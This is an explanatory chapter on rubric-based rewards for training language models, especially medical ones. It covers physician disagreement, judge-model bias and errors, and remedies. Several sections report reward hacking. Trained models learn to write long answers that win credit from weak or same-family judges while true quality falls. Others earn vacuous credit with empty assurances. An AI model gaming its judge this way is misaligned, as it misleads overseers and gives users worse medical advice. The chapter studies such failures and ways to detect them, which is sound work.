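Computing a reward from a rubric and a formula requires deciding whether each answer meets each criterion. In training, a judge model makes these decisions. The medical runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used batches of 64 prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt and about 30 criteria per rubric, or roughly 15,000 verdicts per batch. People could check only a small sample of them. But physicians have marked smaller sets of answers, and their marks give an idea of how much discretion a written criterion leaves.

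### How often physicians disagree

To test its judge model, OpenAI had physicians mark replies against HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed the resulting 60,896 judgments, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. A case is one reply checked against one criterion. The physicians marked the criterion as met, rather than not met, in 77% of judgments. Almost every case had exactly two markers, and the markers disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

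Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated where the variation in the marks came from. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variance and the criterion's identity explained 15.8%, which left 81.8% unexplained. Physicians typically differed from the average by about 7 percentage points in how often they chose "met", and criteria differed by about 17 points in how often they were marked "met".

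The criterion a reply has to meet therefore matters more than whether the marker is generally lenient or strict. Leaving out the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 points. Physicians who marked cases in their own specialty did not disagree noticeably less, although the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had marked.

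The criterion matters mostly because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Its identity explained only 3.6 to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Besides being lenient or strict overall, a physician may be strict about emergency referrals and relaxed about tone. When the researchers allowed for such combinations of physician and criterion, the combinations accounted for about half of the 15.8% previously attributed to the criterion.

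The 81.8% must include real differences between replies as well as disagreement between physicians, since some replies meet a criterion and others don't, though Borgohain and Mariathas describe all of it as noise in the physicians' judgments. The published figures allow a rough split. For yes-or-no marks, the variance due to disagreement is half the rate at which two markers disagree, or about 0.11 of a total of 0.18. After subtracting the part due to leniency, about 59 of the 81.8 points come from disagreement over particular replies and about 23 from the replies themselves.

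The analysis can't show how much depends on who writes the criteria. All 34 came from a consensus process, so no physician marked against another individual's rubric. If one author rewards caffeine for a drowsy mother and another penalizes it, as happened in the HealthBench rubric on postpartum depression, these data would not show the difference. No physician marked the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individual physicians' inconsistency rather than lasting differences of opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who were shown the same borderline biopsies again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

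Most HealthBench criteria apply to only one conversation, and physicians seem to disagree about those nearly as often. When Hisada and colleagues had two physicians mark the same replies against their Japanese rubrics, the physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria. Their total scores for the same reply differed by an average of 0.235, where a perfect score is 1.

### Missing information in the prompt

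Borgohain and Mariathas looked for features that would predict disagreement, including medical specialty, the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion. Most predicted very little, and the clearest exception was missing information. Physicians had labeled the kind of uncertainty in the conversation for 8,526 of the cases. Among these, markers disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user had left something out or put it ambiguously, 13.4% where the user had supplied the facts but the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain.

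This suggests that the person who writes the prompt can reduce the marker's discretion by including details such as the patient's age or a list of medicines. The effect would probably be modest, because the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Conversations that lack information also tend to have different criteria, such as whether the reply asks for it, and these may be harder to mark. Real users often leave things out, and a model trained only on complete prompts would get no practice in asking for them.

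### The judge's agreement with physicians

The simplest test of a judge model is how often it agrees with physicians, but the result can mislead. On marks like OpenAI's, a judge that always answered "met" would agree 77% of the time. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, therefore compares candidate judges separately on the criteria physicians marked as met and those they marked as not met. Many researchers use macro F1, which averages a score for each verdict, giving the two equal weight. A verdict's score drops when the judge misses cases of it or gives it wrongly. The judge that always answers "met" would get about 0.44 out of 1.

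On OpenAI's set of physicians' marks, GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, the average physician scored 0.65, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scored 0.62. A model can outscore the average physician here without having better medical judgment. When physicians split on a borderline reply, a judge that reliably gives the more common verdict agrees with more of them than a physician with unusual views does.

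A judge's score also depends on which physicians it is compared with. *ClinConsensus* compared its judges with two groups of doctors on 82,500 decisions. GPT-5.1 scored 0.779 against a group of 90 doctors, mostly residents, but 0.738 against 45 more senior doctors. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored slightly higher against both groups.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), which included HealthBench among its tests, found that clarifying rubrics made judge models agree more with one another but no more with people. A developer who measured only agreement among judges could easily mistake the increase for progress.

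The developer or research team picks the judge. OpenAI chose GPT-4.1 for HealthBench. The *MAM-AI* team compared five models on 6,853 physician-labeled items and chose gpt-oss-120b, which was slightly strict, partly because it is an open model they could run on their own hardware, so the scoring was free to repeat. Cost matters even more in training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that weak judges remain common partly because they are cheap. The rubric writers did not choose the judge in any of these projects, so a physician who writes "conveys appropriate urgency" has no control over which model decides what is appropriate.

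### Favoring its own answers

A judge model can also favor its own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models answer the same prompts and mark one another's answers. They first used criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or a unit test for code, so they knew which verdicts were wrong. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly credited its own answers by the rate at which it wrongly credited unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no bias.

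On the code tests, most judges had a ratio clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 was right about 97% of the time on this task, so the ratio compares two small error rates. When the programs were grouped by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and to zero in the easiest group. On the simpler writing instructions, the bias was statistically clear for only two judges.

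HealthBench has no program that determines the correct verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own answers more than 4 points too high out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, nearly 11 points too high. The bias was larger on criteria that penalize faults, and larger on subjects such as communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy. Meta's two Llama judges were less likely to wrongly credit their own answers than other models' answers. Because the reference verdicts came from models, part of a judge's apparent bias may reflect tastes that physicians share but the majority of the five models does not.

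Four points can change the ranking when products are compared. Hisada and colleagues therefore report a second judge's ranking for any model from the same developer as their main judge. On the writing instructions, a vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

The effect on training is less obvious. All the rollouts in a group come from the same model, and GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so a judge that added 4 points to every rollout would change nothing. The bias matters if the judge favors rollouts that resemble its own writing, because the update would then make that style more likely. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but they did not test this in training.

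### Verdicts predicted from the criterion

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) asked whether judges' verdicts depend enough on the answers. They had Qwen2.5-7B mark four models' answers to HealthBench, then trained a small classifier to predict the verdicts from each criterion's text alone. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the two verdicts, was 0.80 to 0.88, where guessing would give 0.50.

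This doesn't show that the judge ignored the answers. Some criteria are hard for any small model to meet, and a classifier can learn to recognize them by their wording. Borgohain and Mariathas found that which criterion was being marked explained some of the variation in physicians' marks too.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote two answers to each of 493 prompts, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge marked both answers correctly in only 37.7% of cases. It gave both the same verdict in 44.4% and reversed the correct verdicts in 17.8%. The researchers checked the answers by hand, but some may still not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended.

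They also kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected for 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge usually marked both versions as not met, which can be correct. An answer that never mentions doctors fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor".

Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, so these failure rates probably don't apply to the best judges. They are still a warning to developers who use small judges to save money. Even a carefully worded and sensibly weighted criterion has little effect if the judge gives the same verdict whatever the answer contains.

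### Judge errors during training

A judge's mistakes during training change the model, just as a wrong answer key would. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI designed their experiment to separate these mistakes from gaps in the rubric.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection written by language models, not experts. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same criteria but had no part in the training. Any gap between the panel's score and the training score therefore came from the judge.

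With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then leveled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the training judge's newly credited criteria, by weight, all three panel members rejected. That share rose over the run from 39 to 65% in medicine and from 63 to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28% and showed no upward trend.

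The share may have risen partly because the model made its real improvements first, leaving mostly false ones. But HealthBench scores from a separate judge also fell late in the run. When trained with the weak judge, the medical model rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% in the second half of the run, still above its score before training. When trained with the stronger judge, it ended at 31.6%. Larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in false credit.

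The judges' accuracy did little to predict this. On answers that medical experts had marked, GPT-4o-mini had a macro F1 of 0.763 and GPT-OSS-120B 0.802, about the same as the panel members. Yet the weak judge produced about seven times as many false credits in training. This can happen because training increases whatever text a judge wrongly credits, while a test on existing answers only measures how often the judge is wrong about typical text.

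The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted part of a criterion that had several parts, credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. Suppose a criterion requires three warning signs with an explanation of each. If the judge also credits a bare list of the signs, an answer that explains them earns no more on that criterion than one that doesn't. Training then doesn't reward the model for adding explanations, and the bare list is easier to write. Both judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that criteria with several parts are risky even with a good judge.

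*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also shows how much the apparent result of training can depend on the judge. Its training judge was Doubao-mini, a ByteDance model. For the model trained with a weighted sum, the 5.5-point gain on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations and the 28.1-point loss on the physicians' consensus criteria were based on scores from a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge, the gain was 17.7 points and the loss was 8.2.

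The judges agreed that one score rose and the other fell, but a developer who used only Doubao-lite would have seen a large improvement with a modest side effect. Before training, Doubao-lite marked 27.5% of the physicians' positive consensus criteria as met while DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked them as not met. After training, this share rose to 44–46%. The model had apparently learned to write answers that satisfy this family of judges but not others.

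The size of the 28.1-point loss is uncertain because DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also a fallible judge. The gap between its agreement with physicians and their agreement with one another was widest on criteria for complex responses (0.45 against 0.57), and the model's answers were four times as long after training. A third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave much lower scores overall but also recorded a large loss, from 33.7 to 14.4.

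In real training, several biases usually act at once, and it is hard to tell when the model began to exploit any of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a test environment where they deliberately gave the judge a known bias. This let them identify when the hacking starts and test whether an AI agent can detect it from the training logs.

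### Criteria that leave something out

A perfect judge would still reward a bad answer if the rubric omitted what was bad about it. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical model trained by the stronger judge. The panel of three models compared its answers with the untrained model's answers to 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it compared the answers without a rubric.

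The judges without a rubric, scoring from 1 to 7, rated the trained model about one point higher for completeness. They rated it 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness, and its overall rating fell by 1.02. The average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778 and contained more false claims.

Even in the comparison without a rubric, the judges had instructions. The researchers told them to count specific false claims and to score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter one that was fully accurate. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but the researchers chose it in advance, and it favors the untrained model's shorter answers. No physicians compared the answers.

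The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. By the researchers' count, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding something. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for correctness and avoidance fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

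*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives evidence that different criteria can produce opposite results even with the same judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge for both the 5.5-point gain and the 28.1-point loss on HealthBench, so the difference came from the criteria. Physicians wrote both sets. A single physician's list for a conversation mostly rewards content, whereas the consensus criteria include requirements such as not burying an emergency referral in text.

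The damage varied by subject. When judges compared medical answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about 66% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. The judges disagreed sharply on science, where the untrained model won 1% of pairs under one and 90% under the other. Both strongly preferred the trained model in writing. The researchers could not explain why writing improved, but extra length is less of a problem in a story than in a reply about a baby's fever.

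Neither project trained a model on experts' rubrics, and physicians' criteria were used only for testing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also used RubricHub for medicine, writing and dialogue, and the model-written rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards* for science. The results therefore show what can happen when a model trains on criteria written by other models. Training on doctors' rubrics might work better or worse. HealthBench's criteria are somewhat more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on inclusion and 22.5% on correctness and avoidance. Judges with and without the rubric preferred the same answer 58.5% of the time on HealthBench prompts, compared with 27.8% on RubricHub prompts. This is a hint that physicians' criteria capture more of what makes an answer good, though the prompts differ as well as the rubrics.

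### Remedies and their results

Using a better judge is the most direct remedy for judge errors. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the stronger judge, overall quality, as rated without a rubric, fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. The stronger judge costs more to run.

The researchers also propose a way to stop training in time without paying for a panel. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference, which they call the self-internalization gap, shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric requires without being shown it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training reward didn't reveal that point, because it kept rising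 almost to the end. But the panel used the same rubric, so this method can't detect anything the rubric leaves out.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes random criteria at each training step so that the model can't adapt to one fixed list. To check for hacking, it has a stronger judge from another model family mark the same answers every 20 steps. It looks for a widening gap between the two judges' scores, because a judge that is always lenient by the same amount would produce a constant gap. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) addresses cases where the total rubric score rises while some parts of the score lag behind. It balances the parts and reports less hacking in chat, science and medicine.

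Other methods change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in model-written rubrics before training begins, on the grounds that methods applied during training leave the faults in place. *MetaRubric* (2026) has a model revise the criteria and weights during training. It mainly targets what it calls vacuous credit, where a judge gives high scores to answers that offer empty assurances and general safety advice but lack the required content.

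The most detailed results are for ProRubric, the method proposed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Before training, a language model sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups. It rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, a condition under which the answer gets no credit for that group. The judge gives one verdict per group, and the answer earns the group's full weight or nothing. The table gives scores for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. The "scope criterion", which the researchers added to every rubric, requires an answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking.

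| Training method | Consensus criteria | Criteria for individual conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum and scope criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric and scope criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drift | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| ProRubric, milder penalty for drift | 48.0 | 30.5 |

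Shorter answers alone recovered almost none of the loss. The strong penalty for drifting from the original model recovered most of it, but mainly by preventing the model from learning much. ProRubric with a milder penalty kept nearly 4 points of the gain and lost about 6 on the consensus criteria, which may be the best trade-off in the table for a developer who cares about both. Every training method in the table still left the consensus score below the untrained model's.

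Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the lost points to what the rubrics omit, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes them to the weighted sum. Each explanation seems to be partly right. In the table, adding the missing scope criterion recovered about 8 of the 28 lost points, grouping the criteria recovered about 11, and doing both recovered about 17. The researchers don't count the scope criterion as part of their method, because it requires nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria used in the test.

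In practice, the scope criterion also penalized extra material much more than missing advice, which its wording doesn't suggest. The training judge marked it as not met for 54.0% of the untrained model's answers. Adding terms from the rubric to those answers raised the figure to 81.7%, but deleting the most important sentence raised it only to 57.1%. Whether a new criterion fixes an omission in a rubric therefore still depends on how the judge applies it.

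In ProRubric, the model that groups the criteria has a good deal of discretion over which failures lose an answer all credit for a group. In one training prompt, a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident asks what the cause could be. ProRubric combined the original rubric's 32 criteria into four groups. An answer gets no credit for the group on medical tests, worth 36 of 233 points, unless it mentions CT scans of both areas. A physician might well consider that too strict for a question about causes, but no physician reviewed the requirement before training.

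## Having a model draft the criteria

Language models wrote the rubrics in most of the training experiments described so far, mainly because experts' time is expensive. Developers can also divide the work between an expert and a model. The expert can write every criterion, correct a model's draft, supply only a reference answer, help write a short list of principles for a model to reuse, or write nothing.

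### Correcting a draft

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had physicians correct a model's draft criteria. The researchers, mostly at the Chinese company Ant Group, collected 7,034 medical questions, each with two answers from language models. Three physicians chose the better answer by majority vote. GPT-5.1 then read the question, both answers and the physicians' choice, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria. One physician suggested corrections and a second checked them, with another round if they disagreed. They settled 75.3% of the rubrics in the first round and the rest within three rounds. Training a small Qwen model with the resulting rubrics raised its score on HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, from 5.2% to 22.9%.

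The work took 111 physicians 632 hours and cost $15,172.80, or about five minutes and $2.16 per rubric. Two physicians reviewed each rubric, so each had less than three minutes, on average, to read a question, two answers and the criteria. The quick agreement may mean the drafts were good, but reviewers in a hurry would also agree quickly.

Some views were excluded before GPT-5.1 drafted the criteria. The three physicians all chose the same answer for only 55.2% of the questions, and for the rest the draft followed the majority. The original users had also picked an answer, but physicians agreed with them only 60 to 64% of the time, and the physicians' majority choice replaced theirs.

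When Hisada and colleagues adapted HealthBench for Japan, specialists accepted GPT-5.5's proposals for 80.7% of the criteria and wrote only 4.4% from scratch. Reviewers later flagged 5.0% of the accepted proposals and 6.7% of the specialists' rewrites, so the model's wording was no worse by that measure. Experts who edit a model's draft can still reject any criterion, but the model makes the initial selection.

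### Supplying only an answer

In the HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a model trained with the physicians' criteria scored 34.8%, and one trained with criteria that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote from reference answers scored 35.9%. The score was 32.0% when o3-mini wrote the criteria without seeing the reference answers.

The 1.1-point lead over the physicians doesn't show that o3-mini wrote better criteria. In another of the project's experiments, training with rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers gave 37.2%, so details of the run can matter at least as much as who wrote the criteria. Still, the physicians' criteria led to a lower score even though they were the same kind that the test used.

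Having the reference answers raised the score from o3-mini's criteria by about 4 points, but using a different model to write the criteria could make up part of that difference. GPT-4o's criteria gave 34.2% without reference answers, close to the physicians' result, while five other models' criteria gave between 31.1 and 32.7%. Training the model to imitate experts' answers gave only 20.4%, so in this experiment the experts' answers were much more useful as a source of criteria than as examples to copy.

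The person who writes the reference answer doesn't decide which parts of it become requirements. In the project's example about a patient with dangerously acidic blood, the reference answer calls about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over four hours "prudent", which leaves room for other doses. The language model turned this into an essential criterion requiring a clear recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents. A doctor who recommended a somewhat different dose for good reasons could fail it.

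Another team at Scale AI got a result more favorable to human authors in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model on 1,500 general prompts and, separately, on 1,864 science and math prompts. Human-written rubrics beat o3-mini's on seven of nine measures. On the measures that used other human-written rubrics for scoring, they led by 2.2 points on general prompts and 2.1 on science and math, close to the 2.8 points by which the physicians beat o3-mini without reference answers.

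Some of the advantage of human rubrics may come from answer length. On AlpacaEval, the model trained with human rubrics won 46.4% of comparisons, and the one trained with o3-mini's rubrics won 39.5%. Corrected for answer length, the figures were 28.0% and 28.2%.

### Reusing a short list

*ClinAlign* also describes a way to avoid paying physicians for every new question. The researchers grouped similar criteria from the 7,034 rubrics and worked with physicians to condense them into 119 principles, sorted by the urgency of the case, the kind of uncertainty, the user's expertise and the task. For 16,872 new questions, GPT-5.1 selected the relevant categories and turned the matching principles into criteria. No physician wrote or reviewed these rubrics individually.

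A principle affects every question in its category, while a physician's edit to a single rubric affects only one prompt. Each new question drew on an average of 22.9 principles, so the average principle influenced the rubrics for about 3,250 questions. Under one principle, responses should use calm, non-alarmist language when a serious cause can't be ruled out. If the physicians had chosen a blunt warning instead, the model would have learned something different from every question in that category. A mistake in a principle would also affect every question in its category.

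The principles are broad, so they leave GPT-5.1 more discretion than a finished criterion would, including over what "calm" requires in a particular case. GPT-5.1 also chooses the category, and if it wrongly labels a dangerous headache as a routine concern, it drafts the rubric without the principles for emergencies.

In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) at the US health company Optum reused criteria that physicians had already written for HealthBench. They took the criteria for tasks such as interpreting laboratory results and writing clinical notes, used software to group those with similar meanings, and refined the groups by hand into 29 shared criteria. For instance, the shared list puts invented patient details and invented laboratory results, which two physicians had penalized separately, under one heading.

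For each conversation, a language model rates how relevant the 29 shared criteria are and keeps an average of 11.5, or about 40%. On new conversations of the same kind, models trained this way did about as well as models trained with physicians' criteria for each conversation, and better than models trained with GPT-4.1's criteria. The shared criteria also gave the best results on a Chinese medical test with a different style of rubric.

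The selection step had a large effect on the smaller of the two trained models, which scored 0.345 out of 1 with selected criteria but only 0.051 when all 29 applied to every conversation. Yang and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences could be chance. They also gave every criterion the same weight, so a physician's decision to deduct 9 points for one fault and 2 for another no longer has any effect. Reuse extended the physicians' reach but reduced their control over priorities, and some of that control passed to the researchers who merged the groups.

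### Writing nothing

Experts can also leave the criteria entirely to models. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested whether a small judge model picks the preferred of two answers more often when the base model it was trained from writes a rubric first. On a hard set of pairs, a judge based on Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric and 62.4% with a randomly chosen one, so the rubrics hardly helped on average.

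The judge's accuracy varied widely around the average, depending on the rubric. GPT-5 rated several rubrics for each of 300 answer pairs. The judge was right 74.7% of the time with the highly rated rubrics and 49.3% of the time with the poorly rated ones, which is worse than with no rubric. Part of this gap is built in, because GPT-5's ratings took into account how well a rubric separated the preferred answer from the rejected one.

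Kawabata and Sugawara therefore trained one model to write helpful rubrics and another to recognize misleading ones. For each pair of answers, they generated 16 rubrics and kept the one that moved the judge furthest toward the preferred answer and the one that moved it furthest away. The judge learned to ignore rubrics it classed as misleading. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 74.7% to 78.5%. This method returns control to the raters who compared the answers, since a rubric counts as good if it leads to their choice. No one has to explain why one answer is better, so there is no written standard for others to challenge.

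### Testing the substitute

Expert and model criteria can produce similar training scores even if they require different things. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, October 2026) tested the overlap by editing answers. GPT-5.6-Terra answered 105 HealthBench questions, and three models, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus-5, wrote rubrics without seeing the physicians' criteria. GPT-5.6-Terra then changed its answers as little as possible to meet every criterion in a model's rubric, and a judge marked the new versions against the physicians' rubrics.

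This test's score is the net number of physicians' criteria that changed from failed to passed, divided by the number that the original answers had failed. The score was 11% with Opus-5's rubrics, and the other two models' rubrics produced no gain distinguishable from zero.

Making answers worse on the model-written criteria affected the physicians' criteria much more than making them better did. When GPT-5.6-Terra edited its answers to fail every model-written criterion, the answers also failed 55 to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met. Similarity of wording and correlation of scores don't reveal this difference, since all three models' rubrics looked moderately good on both measures.

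The likely reason is that most rubric writers think of the same basic requirements, and a strong model's first answer already meets them. Suppose an answer about chest pain urges emergency care but doesn't ask when the pain began, as the physician's rubric requires, or list hospital tests, as the model's rubric requires. Adding the tests would meet the model's criterion but not the physician's, while deleting the emergency advice would fail a criterion in both rubrics. When Skalnes and colleagues edited answers to meet one failed model-written criterion at a time, 82 to 87% of the edits didn't increase the number of physicians' criteria the answer met.

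The result looks bad for model-written rubrics as a training target, but meeting the physicians' rubric also did little to help an answer meet the models' rubrics. The experiment didn't compare rubrics written separately by two physicians. Those might well show the same pattern, because once an answer covers the basics, each author's remaining criteria reflect personal priorities.

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compares rubrics that clinicians and OpenAI's o3 wrote separately for the same medical visits. The researchers used the rubrics to rank AI-written clinical notes and measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. In the first four experiments, tau was 0.47 to 0.57 between two clinicians and 0.34 to 0.44 between a clinician and o3. In the last three, where the notes were generally better, it was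 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians and 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician and o3.

By the end, o3 could stand in for a second clinician, largely because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less with each other by then. This supports using a model's rubric where a developer would accept any competent doctor's, but not where the developer wants a particular specialist's priorities.

A weaker model can also gain a lot from criteria that add little to a strong one. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long answers with citations. Training on criteria that no expert had written raised its score on HealthBench's physician-written criteria from 38.1 to 52.8. Before this training, the model probably failed many of the requirements that most criteria writers would think of, whereas GPT-5.6-Terra already met them.

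According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, models tend to write criteria about format and length and to miss unstated limits, such as whether a task is possible at all. On 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, replacing models' rubrics with human-written ones raised judges' accuracy by an average of 27%.

*RubricBench* (2026) includes a programming request that can't be fulfilled. The human rubric required the answer to admit this, while the model's rubric checked for particular software libraries and passed an answer that the human author rejected. Of the automatic methods tested, the one that covered the most human criteria (53.8%) started from a list of general criteria that people had chosen. In medicine, *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models capture some of the broad intent but miss detailed clinical requirements. Showing them rubrics for similar questions made their wording more like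 the physicians', but without a corresponding improvement in meaning.

### The same task, a different rubric

A model asked twice for a rubric will write two different ones. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much this matters for code. For each of 100 bug fixes or new features from SWE-bench Verified, a model explored the project's code and wrote a rubric before seeing any attempted solution. The researchers repeated this three times. They also had a judge mark the same solutions five times against one fixed rubric.

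On a scale from 0 to 1, scores had a standard deviation of 0.081 between rubrics, about four times the 0.020 between repeated markings. Checking only whether the judge marks consistently would therefore miss most of the random variation. On average, a solution's score changed by about 0.11 when the model wrote a new rubric.

The order of the answers changed too, which matters because a change that affected every answer equally would cancel out in training. The rankings of four solutions to the same task had a Kendall's tau of 0.73 to 0.75 between rubrics, compared with 0.96 between repeated markings. Ignoring ties, about one pair in eight swapped places with a new rubric, compared with one in 50 when the judge marked again with the same rubric. The four solutions included the project's own fix and the best and worst attempts, so rollouts from a single model, which are usually closer in quality,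 might swap places more often.

These differences partly average out over many tasks. The sets of rubrics were about equally good at scoring solutions that passed the project's tests above those that failed. For a single prompt, though, some of what a human author would decide is left to chance. Human authors also differ from one another, but Gerek and colleagues had no rubrics by separate engineers to compare, so it isn't clear whether the model is less consistent than a team of people.

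### Criteria that change during the work

Experts can't foresee everything either. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software developers define criteria for a model that extracted names of people, companies and other things from tweets. The developers could edit criteria suggested by GPT-4, and they marked the model's outputs as good or bad.

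Their criteria changed as they read, which the researchers call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Two first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. Another, unsure whether the model could extract "Nike" from a hashtag, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before they judge outputs. Nine people working on one loosely defined task are weak evidence for such a general claim, and a physician with a stroke guideline probably knows more of the criteria in advance. The developers who changed "every" to "most" may have realized that the first rule was unreasonable, or they may have lowered their standard to fit what the model produced. In training, a standard lowered this way would reward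 the model for failing to improve.

Rezaei and colleagues built this kind of revision into training, with a model as the reader. In one of their examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the human rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds the irrelevant detail that the deposit dissolves slightly in acid gets the same 9 points. The rubric's author had no reason to think of that detail before a model wrote it.

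At each step, the method pairs eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version. For each pair, o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. The software removes duplicates, adds about eight new criteria to the human ones and calculates the reward. Compared with human rubrics alone, the added criteria raised the score on human-written criteria from 61.0 to 63.2 on general prompts and from 39.2 to 41.5 on science and math. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 46.4% to 55.0%, and some of that gain remained after correcting for length.

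The general prompts averaged 10.4 human-written criteria each, so o3-mini wrote more than two-fifths of the items in the combined list. It also chose the weights for its items, under instructions to consider how important they were relative to the existing ones. The people who wrote the original criteria didn't approve the additions or see how much these reduced the share of their own.

*DR Tulu* went further and used no expert criteria. GPT-4.1 wrote the first criteria for most prompts after reading search results, and those criteria stayed in place throughout training. At each step, GPT-4.1 also read rollouts from the model being trained and added criteria for new strengths and faults, such as copying a source word for word to make citations look accurate. Without these additions, the average score on three tests was up to 2 points lower.

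The software then dropped any added criterion that gave all the answers the same mark and kept those on which the marks varied most. This saves money and focuses the reward on differences among the current answers, but it would also remove the criterion against copying once the model stopped copying. If the copying returned, nothing would penalize it until GPT-4.1 detected it again.

With both methods, a model makes some decisions about criteria after reading the answers, as preference raters did. The researchers decide what it looks for by giving it instructions, which are the same for every prompt. Rezaei and colleagues told o3-mini to base every new criterion on something in one of the two answers and not to use its own knowledge. If both answers about chest pain leave out the ambulance, o3-mini has no difference to report, and only a criterion written in advance can penalize the omission.

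## Collecting criteria from many people

A developer can also ask members of the public to read some answers and then write criteria. OpenAI did this for CoVal, a collection of rubrics for questions on which people's values differ, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 participants from 19 countries.

Each participant worked through up to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and then rated six supplied criteria from −10 to 10. A negative rating meant that an answer should avoid what the criterion described, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared about it. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria.

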